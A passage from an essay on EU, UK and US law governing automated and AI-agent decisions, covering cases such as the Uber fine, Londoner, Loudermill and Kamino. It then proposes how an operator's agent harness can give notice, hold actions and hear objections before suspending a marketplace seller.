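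The EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, although the article's word "right" suggests that people have to claim it. An operator can therefore break the rule even if nobody has complained. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this stricter reading to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017.

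The prohibition has three exceptions. An operator may decide automatically if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the operator must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain the safeguards.

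The marketplace would struggle to fit the lens seller's suspension into any of these exceptions. Accepting the terms of service is not explicit consent to automated suspension. The preamble says a law may authorise automated decisions to prevent fraud, but the company would have to point to such a law. The authorities read the remaining exception, for contracts, narrowly. They don't consider automation "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work, and here an analyst could have read the file before the suspension.

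Article 22 covers a "decision", which probably includes an agent's actions. Under the preamble, a decision "may include a measure", and a suspension is a measure. In *SCHUFA* the Court also held that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the fraud flag that the marketplace's agent adds to a shared record might count as a separate decision about the seller if other services rely heavily on it.

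Article 22 protects the person whom the decision concerns. A buyer whose lens order the agent cancels is also affected, but losing one order is unlikely to count as significant. The article doesn't apply if an analyst genuinely considers each suspension before it happens. The authorities' guidelines rule out a "token" review, so approving whatever the agent proposes wouldn't be enough.

### The Uber fine

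The largest fine so far under Article 22 concerned suspensions much like the lens seller's. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives the number of drivers as 171. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam.

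The Dutch authority found that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts on its own between 2018 and 2022. It deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently for persistently low ratings. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that these decisions were automated because no human took part in them, and that they affected drivers significantly because a blocked driver can't take rides. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers as much about the automation as Article 13 of the GDPR requires.

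In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It had already fined the company €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside Europe, both after the same complaint. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the new fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, below the legal maximum of 4%.

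Uber disputes the findings, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*). The fraud software had flagged some drivers for unnecessary detours that raised the fare, and others for accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

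Uber's records should show whether a human reviewed the permanent deactivations. Its other defence, that a brief suspension does not affect a driver "significantly", raises a legal question that matters to every operator whose agent suspends first and checks later. The Dutch authority treated the loss of income as a significant effect. If the courts disagree, an agent could perhaps freeze an account for an hour without falling under Article 22, as long as a person reviewed the freeze within that hour.

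Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first, but she did not say that Uber should have asked the drivers. Uber would have satisfied Article 22 if a human had carefully checked the map, seen a detour and suspended the driver without asking about it.

The case also shows how slowly a regulator can provide a remedy after the fact. The decision came six years after the complaint and up to eight years after the earliest deactivations. The fine doesn't go to the drivers, but a separate article lets them sue for compensation.

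### Must the operator listen before it decides?

Article 22 doesn't specify when people can use their rights to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The more common reading is that these rights apply after the decision. People can only contest a decision that exists, and the preamble mentions an explanation of the decision "reached". The article's structure also supports this reading, because if a human had meaningfully intervened beforehand, the decision would no longer be solely automated and the article would not apply. Alfrink and colleagues called this kind of request necessarily post-hoc.

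But the right to express a view is separate from the right to contest, and it would add little if people could use it only while contesting. The GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, listed "arrangements allowing him to put his point of view" among the safeguards for automated decisions, without suggesting that they applied only after the decision. The GDPR's safeguards must also be "suitable", and a right to contest is a poor safeguard for someone whose loss is irreversible. Almada's call for contestation at every stage of a system's life also supports letting people give their view before a decision.

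The Court of Justice doesn't appear to have settled the question. The "after" reading seems to fit the text better, but it means after the decision is made, not after it takes effect. Article 22 doesn't forbid the marketplace from delaying a suspension while the seller contests it, but it doesn't clearly require a delay either.

To contest an automated action, a person needs to know why the agent acted. The GDPR requires operators to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and in February 2025 the Court of Justice held that this means explaining the procedure and principles they actually applied. An operator that considers these a trade secret must submit that claim to an authority or court rather than refuse to answer.

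Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the prohibition as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, operators could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision, which would remove the marketplace's main difficulty. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the wider package on 21 October. The next step, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, is negotiation between the EU's institutions. In mid-November, Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the changes as planned. Until the EU adopts them, operators have to follow the original text.

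### Platform workers and marketplace sellers

The EU has a stricter rule for people who work through platforms such as Uber. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, or any equally harmful decision. The rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees. It has no exceptions for consent or contracts, so an agent could recommend a suspension or carry one out, but it couldn't decide on one.

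The platform must give written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it can't. The directive therefore requires a human decision beforehand and allows a review afterwards, but again the worker has no right to speak before the human decides.

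Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a platform has to check the law of each country where its workers are based.

The lens seller sells goods, not her labour, so the directive wouldn't help her. A 2019 EU regulation on fairness for businesses that sell through online platforms is more relevant to her. A marketplace that restricts or suspends individual listings must give the seller reasons before or when it does so. If it ends its service to her altogether, it must normally give reasons at least 30 days beforehand, with exceptions such as repeated breaches of its terms. The marketplace must also let her clarify the facts through its complaints process.

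Those 30 days are the closest these laws come to a period for objecting beforehand. But it is unclear whether temporarily suspending a whole shop counts as suspending listings or ending the service, so a marketplace could try to avoid the 30 days by calling every closure temporary. The Commission has also proposed repealing this regulation, as part of the package that would change Article 22.

### The EU AI Act

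Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation after an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 86 doesn't let them contest the decision, although an explanation could help them contest it under another law.

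The high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring, and deciding who gets public benefits. Its entry on credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and no entry covers suspending marketplace sellers, so the lens seller would probably have no claim under it.

The start date is also in some doubt. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that, a few weeks before that date, the Council approved amendments postponing the Act's main duties for listed high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on systems being classified as high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can use it before December 2027.

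The Act fits agents only partly. Its definition of an AI system describes them well, since it includes systems that act with some autonomy and influence "physical or virtual environments". But the Act classifies systems mainly by the purpose their provider intends, and a general-purpose office agent has no single purpose. It might sort job applications one day and order paper the next. An organisation that starts using such an agent for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, and it may not realise this if an employee made the change with one instruction.

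Article 86 is also written for cases where a system produces an output and an organisation then decides. When an agent itself refuses a benefit claim, the organisation makes no separate decision. A court could sensibly treat the agent's refusal as the organisation's decision, because otherwise organisations could avoid the duty to explain by removing the human decision-maker.

### The United Kingdom

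Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with four new ones, 22A to 22D, from 5 February 2026. Operators no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

They must have safeguards that tell people about the decisions taken about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decisions. These rights are close to the EU's, but EU law also prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. A French driver can therefore argue that Uber should not have let software suspend him at all, while a British driver would usually have to argue that the safeguards were inadequate.

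The British wording also makes it harder to argue for a hearing beforehand, because the safeguards apply to decisions already "taken". As in the EU, an operator could hold a decision before it takes effect so that people can use the safeguards first, but the Act doesn't require this.

### California lets the operator choose

California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027. They cover "significant decisions" to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. They bind only businesses that the state's privacy law covers. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes these as businesses with annual revenue above about $28 million, those that handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, and those that earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data.

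Such a business must give notice when or before it collects the data it plans to use. The notice must explain how the system works and how the business would decide about someone who opts out. The business must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, and it can choose which. Some uses need neither, including certain hiring tools that assess only a candidate's ability to do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate.

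An opt-out lets a job applicant refuse the automated method before anyone has proposed to reject her, which is different from objecting to a proposed rejection. If the agent later confuses her employment record with somebody else's, the opt-out doesn't let her point out the error before the rejection goes out. She can point it out in an appeal, but only after the rejection. An operator could offer both, which would probably serve her better than either alone.

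A business can also avoid the rules by using a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

### Colorado covers actions but excludes fraud prevention

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It is unusually clear about agents because it defines a "consequential decision" as a "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer. The action must concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare, or essential government services and benefits.

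The law excludes content moderation and "technologies used for fraud prevention". It would not protect the lens seller, both because she is not an employee or applicant and because the agent suspended her for suspected fraud. The fraud exclusion covers some of the actions where a false accusation does the most damage. Lawmakers presumably didn't want thieves to be warned before an action, but that hardly explains why a person should have no right to a review afterwards.

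Suppose instead that a landlord in Denver uses an agent to screen tenants, and the agent rejects a nurse after confusing her with someone who was evicted. Before the agent runs, the landlord has to tell her that they use such technology, but a prominent public notice is enough. After rejecting her, the landlord has 30 days to explain the decision, the agent's role in it, and her rights. She can have the record corrected, and she can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". By then the flat may well have gone to someone else, and the law doesn't require the landlord to hold it for her.

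The reviewer must be trained, be able to change the decision, consider the available, relevant primary evidence, and not default to the agent's output. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. If he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must normally give the operator 60 days to fix it before he enforces the law. The nurse can't sue under this law, though she keeps her rights under other laws.

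Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 11 August as the date of the first draft and 26 October as the date of a public hearing. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August draft would require operators to presume that review is reasonable after severe and irreversible denials of basic needs. This is better than no presumption, but it is odd because a review after an irreversible denial can't restore what the person lost.

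The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, thinks the October draft rules go too far in presuming that an AI output influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it and the outcome matched. In the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues that this penalises accuracy, because it also catches a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. That is a fair worry, but the operator can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. Without the presumption, an operator could avoid the law by having a person approve every output, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that this was happening.

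At least part of what the Chamber calls excessive is already law, because the statute requires the primary evidence and the rule against defaulting to the output. Crenshaw also says that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, which leaves out at least these two requirements.

In Contestability's comment *Making review rights usable*, the researcher Kerry Thornhill proposes protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. For the nurse, that could mean keeping the flat off the market for two days. Thornhill doesn't claim that Colorado law already requires this protection.

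### Why the Constitution doesn't bind the marketplace

The US Constitution generally doesn't fill these gaps when a private company acts, however much power the company has. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids any *state* to deprive a person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fifth Amendment binds the federal government. *Goldberg* and *Mathews* both concern what people are owed before they lose something, but both were cases about governments.

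The Supreme Court applied this limit strictly in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974). A private electricity company had cut off Catherine Jackson's supply over unpaid bills, and she argued that it owed her notice and a hearing first. The state regulated the company heavily and may have given it a monopoly, but the Court held that the Constitution didn't apply because the state had not ordered the cut-off. Losing electricity may be as serious as losing a welfare payment, but the test was who had acted, not how much harm the action did.

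Courts make exceptions, for example when a company performs a function that only governments have traditionally performed, or when the government compels the company to act or acts jointly with it. A company does not qualify merely because it is large, regulated or hard to avoid. An online marketplace would almost certainly not qualify.

A public body has the same legal duties when it uses software bought from a private company. Houston's school district rated teachers with a private vendor's secret algorithm and could dismiss them for low scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check the scores. If a state agency uses an agent to stop benefits, it owes recipients the same process as if an official had stopped them. If a private marketplace used the same agent, its sellers would have no constitutional claim.

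Legislatures can still impose similar duties on companies by statute. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should create an individual right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions. They want this right to supplement rules that govern whole systems, such as audits, because those rules may do little for one person with a wrong result. They compare ways of contesting by whether the law sets precise rules or a loose standard, and whether it provides only a procedure or also a substantive right to a particular outcome.

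The GDPR's right to contest can be read as a loose, mostly procedural standard. It doesn't set a deadline, a form of hearing or a test for when the person should win, so each operator largely designs its own process. That flexibility is useful when one article has to cover decisions about both loans and taxi drivers, but it leaves the person, who is the weaker party, depending on a procedure the operator wrote.

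American law has more precise models, and Kaminski and Urban examine two that differ in when the affected person can object. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder who disputes a charge in writing can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. The company has at most 90 days, and it can't try to collect the money or report it as overdue in the meantime. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that receives a copyright complaint generally takes the material down to keep its legal protection. The person who posted it can then object, and the website restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

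Both statutes apply to private companies, so a hold is legally possible even when the operator is private. During a dispute, Congress let the cardholder keep the money under one statute and kept the material offline under the other. Those choices determine who bears the harm until the dispute is resolved, a decision that most of the newer laws on automated decisions leave to the operator.

### The rules side by side

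The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Before" and "after" refer to the moment an action takes effect.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What comes before | What comes after | Is an agent's action covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Companies and public bodies | General information; a human decision unless an exception applies | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view and contest; timing disputed | Yes, if fully automated and significant |
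| EU Platform Work Directive | Labour platforms, through national law | A human decision to restrict, suspend or end an account; reasons by the day it takes effect | Review, with a reply within two weeks | Yes, but the agent may not decide |
| EU regulation on platforms and business users (2019) | Online marketplaces and similar services | Reasons by the time listings are suspended; normally 30 days' notice before service ends | Internal complaint | Yes, whoever or whatever decides |
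| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations using listed high-risk systems | Nothing under this article | Explanation on request | Unclear if the agent acts alone |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Companies and public bodies | No human decision required, except for some uses of sensitive data | Information, representations, human intervention, contest | Yes, if fully automated and significant |
| California rules (from 1 January 2027) | Businesses above set thresholds | Notice, and an opt-out unless the business offers a human appeal | Access to information; a human appeal if it replaces the opt-out | Yes, if it provides or denies a listed service without human involvement |
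| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Organisations doing business in the state, with exemptions | General notice, which can be a public posting | Explanation within 30 days, correction, human review if commercially reasonable | Yes, expressly, but not fraud prevention or content moderation |
| US Constitution, due process | Governments, and rarely private parties | Notice and some kind of hearing in many cases | A fuller hearing in many cases | Yes, if the government takes away life, liberty or property |

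## Designing notice and a prior objection

Most laws on automated decisions leave operators to design their own objection procedures. Operators can borrow from courts and public agencies, which have argued for more than a century about whom to warn before a tax, a benefit cut or a dismissal, how long to wait, and what to do about people who don't answer. The cases below bind public bodies, not marketplaces, but the design problems are much the same.

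### Who receives the notice

In January 1900 a group of Denver landowners objected to paying for the paving of Eighth Avenue. The city had announced each plot's share of the cost in a newspaper and promised to hear any written complaint filed within thirty days. The owners filed one on eleven grounds, including that the charges for particular plots exceeded the benefit from the paving. The council met without telling them, recorded that nobody had complained about how it divided the cost, and approved the charges.

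In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court voided charges to property owners for paving a street because the owners had been allowed to object only in writing. They were also entitled to support their objections with "argument however brief" and, if necessary, with informal proof. But the city didn't owe them a hearing on whether to pave the street at all.

In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado officials had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%, and the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that they had not heard from anyone in the city first. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, accepted that this could be unjust to an owner whose land was already valued in full. But he thought it impracticable to give everyone a direct voice in a rule that applies to more than a few people. Wikipedia's article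 on the case summarises the holding as limiting due process to cases where officials affect a small number of people exceptionally, and on individual grounds.

In 1915 "a small number" and "individual grounds" usually went together, because officials could judge only so many cases one by one. An agent can judge 10,000 sellers in a month, each on her own facts. Whether a seller can object beforehand should then depend on the individual grounds. The lens seller should be heard because she knows about the house move and the adapters, however many other sellers the agent flags that month. The marketplace should therefore write to her by name before suspending her, and publish a draft before changing the fraud rule for everyone.

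Publication protects sellers less than it protected Denver's landowners. Holmes relied on citizens' power over those who make general rules, but sellers can't vote out the fraud team. A marketplace that relies on publication should at least answer the comments it gets.

The buyers with open orders are affected too, but telling them about the suspicion would damage the seller's reputation before she has responded to it. The company can ask them whether they would accept a delay, without mentioning fraud.

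### What the notice contains

In 1981 Congress reduced the share of a household's earnings that officials ignored when calculating food stamps, from 20% to 18%. Massachusetts wrote to more than 16,000 households that it would reduce or end their benefits, without saying which or by how much. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the notice in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), because Congress had changed the law for everyone and the state was not judging anyone's individual circumstances. The Court acknowledged that the state might well have been able to use its computers to give each household its own figures, but found no rule that required it to.

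Justice Brennan's dissent seems a better guide to designing notice. A household that doesn't know its new benefit amount can't tell whether officials have miscalculated it, so it doesn't know whether to ask for a hearing. An agent that proposes a suspension already has the details and can add them to the message with almost no effort.

For cuts based on a household's own circumstances, federal rules already required a fuller notice. It had to give:

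- the proposed action and the reason for it;
- the right to a hearing;
- a telephone number and, if possible, the name of someone to ask;
- whether benefits would continue in the meantime;
- the household's liability to repay any excess it received while waiting;
- any free legal help available.

This list omits the evidence, which an accused seller probably needs most. EU customs law comes closer. The article *CJEU on the right to be heard* (2023) quotes a rule that customs authorities must tell an applicant the grounds for an adverse decision, and let the applicant respond, before making it.

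Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable* (2026) shows why the grounds need to be specific. In an invented case by Kerry Thornhill, a bank requires loan applicants to earn 30,000 Hong Kong dollars a month. Mei Lau earns 24,000 in salary and 6,000 from a services contract, but the bank's agent mistakes the 6,000 for transfers between her own accounts and refuses her a loan. The notice names the category of payment the agent excluded, so she can explain what the payments are. If the notice had said only "insufficient income", she might have sent the bank another payslip.

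Specific reasons also help thieves, who can learn what to avoid next time. A reasonable compromise is to give a seller the facts about her own account but not the thresholds or the score. She needs to know that the company is worried about a login from a new city, but not how many refund requests would have triggered the agent.

### How long the window lasts

The Missouri Department of Social Services' *Legal Aspects Manual* requires staff to mail written notice at least ten days before they cut benefits. It attributes this rule to *Goldberg*, although the Supreme Court did not object to seven days' notice in that case. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, where the detainees faced removal from the country, the Court found about 24 hours' notice plainly too short.

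European judges have avoided setting a single period for people to respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Kamino International Logistics BV v Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2014) cites an earlier case about a national law that gave taxpayers between 8 and 15 days to comment. In that case, the Court left national judges to check whether the period suited the particular person or business and allowed a real defence.

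Ten days would be far too long for the marketplace in the invented example. Each extra day lets 9,600 real fraudsters keep trading at a cost of €40 each, or €384,000 in all. A ten-day window would therefore allow €3.84 million of fraud, which is more than all the wrongful suspensions cost under an appeal alone. Each extra percentage point of errors caught spares four sellers an average loss of €6,840, or €27,360 in all, so a third day would be worth its cost only if it raised the share of errors caught from 70% to about 84%.

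The window for objecting should be long enough for a seller to see the message as well as answer two questions. Answering might take her five minutes, but she may not see the message until she has finished driving to her new city. The window should start when the message arrives somewhere she normally looks, and if she hasn't opened it after a day, she should get a text or a call. If these fail too, the operator could extend the window once before taking any step it can't reverse.

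### When the hold starts

An operator can automatically pause an action for the whole objection period, pause it only if someone objects, or make the affected person apply for a pause and justify it.

Under the food-stamp law in *Atkins*, a household that asked for a hearing in time kept its old benefits until officials decided the case. This rule is generous to people who reply, since they don't have to show that they will win, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the notice. An earlier Massachusetts notice gave households ten days to ask for a hearing, but its date was ambiguous, so they couldn't tell when the ten days ended. A judge stopped the state from using that notice to cut benefits.

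*Kamino* concerned a hold on payment that people had to request. Two customs agents had declared party tents as garden umbrellas, which meant paying duty of 4.7% instead of 12.2%. In 2005 a Dutch inspector demanded the difference without hearing them first, although they could object afterwards. EU law includes a general right to be heard, under which public authorities must let people comment before taking a decision that significantly harms their interests, even if no statute requires it. The Dutch government replied that it sent too many demands to hear everybody beforehand, and that it usually postponed payment for anyone who objected and asked.

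The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a later hearing can be enough, but only if people can get the demand suspended until officials have had a chance to correct it. Suspension need not be automatic, but it must be available where there is good reason to doubt the decision or to fear irreparable damage, and officials may not read those conditions narrowly. The Court contrasted this with a case about a penalty that stopped having effect as soon as the person filed a reasoned objection.

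The two firms gained little, because they admitted that hearing them before the demand would not have changed the outcome. Under EU law, judges annul a decision for lack of a hearing only if a hearing might have changed the result. That rule suits a judge reviewing a complete file, but an operator shouldn't use it to decide whom to hear. Before the marketplace asked the lens seller, it had good reason to think that her answer would make no difference.

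Requiring people to apply for a hold is easiest for the operator, but it favours those who can write a persuasive application at short notice. For an agent's actions, it seems better to apply a hold automatically during a short window, and any objection should extend it until someone decides the case. People who never reply still get the full window, and those who do reply don't have to argue successfully for a hold before anyone considers their objection.

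### What silence means

The operator also has to decide what to do if nobody replies before the deadline. Honest people seem more likely to reply, so silence may be some evidence of wrongdoing, but it is weak evidence if dishonest people reply almost as often.

Suppose that, in the example, 280 of the 400 wrongly flagged sellers reply and 120 don't. If half of the 9,600 fraudsters also reply, 4,920 people stay silent, and 120 of them, or 2.4%, are innocent. The agent's error rate across all flagged sellers was 4%, so a silent seller is only slightly more likely to be guilty than flagged sellers overall. Even if nine in ten fraudsters stayed silent, about 1.4% of the silent sellers would be innocent.

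So silence should end the hold but shouldn't count as evidence against the seller. The operator decides on the evidence it already has, records that she didn't respond rather than that she "did not dispute" the charge, and still lets her appeal. A bounced message doesn't count as silence, so the operator should try another address before it acts.

The effect of silence can also vary by step. After two days without an answer, the marketplace might hide the lens seller's listings, which it can easily restore, but wait another week before adding the fraud flag to a record that other services read.

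### Who decides, and on what file

An agent shouldn't decide objections to its own proposals, and a second program built on the same model may make the same mistakes. The analyst who approved the suspension is also a poor choice. A colleague from another team, whose bonus doesn't depend on fraud losses, is probably independent enough for a quick check, provided someone outside the company can hear an appeal later.

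Whoever decides needs enough power for the kind of objection that people make. In a second version of Thornhill's loan example, the agent makes no mistake. The bank's rule excludes contracts that a client can end on less than 90 days' notice, and Mei Lau's can end on 30. She accepts the calculation but asks why the bank then counts the entire income as zero. The reviewer can check the sum but can't change the rule, so he tells her that the refusal stands and her question remains open, and he refers it to the people responsible for the policy. This is more honest than telling her that her objection failed. (Thornhill's bank reviews a refusal it has already issued, but the same division of powers applies before an action.)

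Even an independent person can decide badly if she sees only one side of the case. This could happen with a tool that the US tax agency, the IRS, is piloting. According to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026), machine-learning models already flag unusual tax returns. The new agent would work on the resulting cases, organising the correspondence and reading the pages that taxpayers send in. Jim Clifford, a senior official, said on 13 November that the agency wants it to "review the response, summarize it, build a case" and hand the case to an employee who decides. He gave no date for wider use and said that people would still make the judgments.

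In Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), Thornhill imagines a taxpayer who explains that she moved house in March and sends her lease, a household bill and a letter from her employer as proof. The agent summarizes these as "address documents provided". An employee working through a queue leaves her return on hold. The taxpayer cannot tell whether anyone saw the employer's letter. Thornhill notes that FedScoop didn't report whether employees would get the original pages or only the summary, so this is a risk of the design and not a known fault of the pilot.

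The risk seems greater where staff are short of time. Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and that its headcount has barely changed since, despite more than 4,000 hires. An employee with a long queue has good reason to trust a tidy summary. An agent that assembled a file to establish fraud may also have arranged everything around that suspicion, so that the taxpayer's reply looks like one more item to explain away.

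An operator can reduce this problem with little effort. The reviewer should read the person's own words and documents before the agent's summary of them. The operator can also send the person the summary and ask whether anything is missing. The lens seller would quickly notice if it left out her faulty adapters, but a reviewer who had never heard of them might not.

### A short hearing first

James Loudermill, a security guard for Cleveland's schools, said on his job application that he had no felony conviction. The school board found a 1968 conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him by letter without asking him about it. He later explained that he thought the offence was a misdemeanour. A referee recommended reinstating him, but the full commission upheld the dismissal about nine months after he appealed.

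The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) requires only a short hearing before such a dismissal, because Ohio law offered a full one afterwards. The employer must tell the employee about the charges, explain its evidence and let him give his side, in person or in writing. The short hearing is "an initial check against mistaken decisions", held to determine whether there are reasonable grounds for the charges and the dismissal.

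The Court's argument for hearing people early applies to more than factual mistakes. Loudermill did have a conviction, and the commission thought that the board was entitled to dismiss him. But the board was also free to keep him, and it was most likely to consider doing so before it had dismissed him. Similarly, if the lens seller admits that she sold bad adapters, the company may be entitled to suspend her but still prefer to let her refund the buyers.

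Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that Loudermill should have had a hearing, but thought that employees who dispute the evidence need more than a chance to reply before they lose their wages. He also observed that an employer has more reason to reach a final decision quickly if it must keep paying wages until then. A short hearing therefore serves the employee well only if the full hearing follows soon.

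For the marketplace, a reply to two questions, and a phone call if the reply is unclear, would probably be enough. *Londoner* required little more than this in 1908. If a reviewer can't decide after ten minutes, the case probably needs the fuller procedure, and the reviewer should keep the hold in place in the meantime if the next step is irreversible.

*Loudermill* also suggests a way to reduce the harm from waiting. An employer that sees a danger in keeping someone at work can suspend him with pay. The marketplace could similarly leave the shop open during the window but hold the money from new orders until the window closes. A thief then gains less from the delay, and an honest seller loses only a couple of days' access to new income. Holding the money is itself a small action without a prior hearing, so the company should release it early to anyone who needs it for rent.

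### Putting the hold into the agent's workflow

The harness, the layer of software between the model and its tools, can carry out the procedure in five stages.

1. *Prepare.* The agent lists each step it proposes and the facts on which that step depends. It can't carry out any of them, because only the harness has the passwords.
2. *Notify.* The harness sends the notice and records whether it arrived.
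3. *Queue.* The steps wait. An objection stops the clock for every step it concerns.
4. *Recheck.* When the window closes, the harness looks up the facts again, since the seller may have settled a refund dispute in the meantime.
5. *Act.* The harness carries out the steps one at a time, the most reversible first, and checks for late objections before each.

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, gives a simple formal rule for whether a proposed action may go ahead. Let $C_1, \dots, C_n$ be conditions that the action $a$ must meet, each with the value 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Then

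$$\text{the agent may carry out } a \iff C_i(a)=1 \text{ for every } i$$

Otherwise the system defers the action, passes it to a person or asks for more information. Under Lavi's rule, a lot of suspicious activity can't outweigh a missing check, as it can in an ordinary risk score that adds up the signs of fraud. In Lavi's example, a platform's model is highly confident that an account is abusive, but the system lacks the context to verify this, so it asks for information instead of disabling the account.

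For the lens seller, the conditions might be that the notice reached her, the window for objecting has closed, no objection is undecided, and the facts in the notice are still true. Lavi deliberately leaves the choice of conditions to each field. The rule is only as good as the conditions chosen. An operator that left out "the notice reached her" would suspend people who never had a chance to reply, even if it applied the rule consistently.

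The recheck can also turn up something new, such as a complaint about a camera that never arrived. The agent shouldn't just add this to the old file and act, because the seller has answered a different accusation. It should send a new notice for the new grounds, although the second objection period could be shorter.

### Challenge periods on blockchains

Some financial software already runs a similar procedure with hardly any human involvement. An *optimistic rollup*, such as Arbitrum or Optimism, processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and posts the results to it. The results become final unless someone challenges them within a set period, typically about a week. Both the party that posts a result and the challenger put down a deposit. The software narrows their dispute to a single step of the computation, which the blockchain can check. The loser forfeits their deposit.

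A computer can check the results in far less than a week. The challenge period is so long partly because an attacker might try to keep an honest challenger's message off the blockchain. The designers had to consider how long someone might be unable to object. The objection period for a seller should likewise account for how long she might be away from her email.

Rollups can reasonably treat silence as acceptance because the data are public, anybody can run a program that checks them, and one honest challenger is enough to stop a false result. But nobody outside the lens seller's circle knows that she has moved house, so if she misses the notice, no stranger will object on her behalf.

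The deposits deter frivolous challenges. Suppose an objector expects to win with probability $w$, would gain $G$ by winning, and loses a deposit $B$ otherwise. Objecting is worthwhile, on average, if

$$w \times G > (1-w) \times B$$

In the marketplace example, an innocent seller with a 70% chance of avoiding a €1,800 loss would risk a deposit of up to €4,200. A fraudster with a 5% chance of making €40 a day for another 60 days would risk only about €126. A €130 deposit would in theory deter only the fraudster, but he could pay it with stolen money, and the seller might not have €130 to spare in the week she moved house.

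Public authorities have faced the same problem. EU customs law at the time of *Kamino* required security before officials suspended a demand for duty, but waived it where it would cause serious economic or social difficulties. For most agent actions, a deposit would probably deter too many honest people to be worthwhile. The rollup also requires the party that proposes a result to put money at stake, and this half of the arrangement is more useful. A marketplace could pay a fixed sum to every seller whose objection succeeds, which would give the fraud team a reason to propose fewer bad suspensions.

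### Unread notices, tired reviewers and mass-produced objections

A message threatening to close an account within two days looks like a phishing email, which many people sensibly delete. So the operator should also put the notice inside the account and ask the seller to log in the way she usually does. New bank details and a strange login can mean a thief has taken over the account, so the operator should also send a copy to the contact details she used before the change, because otherwise the thief may answer for her.

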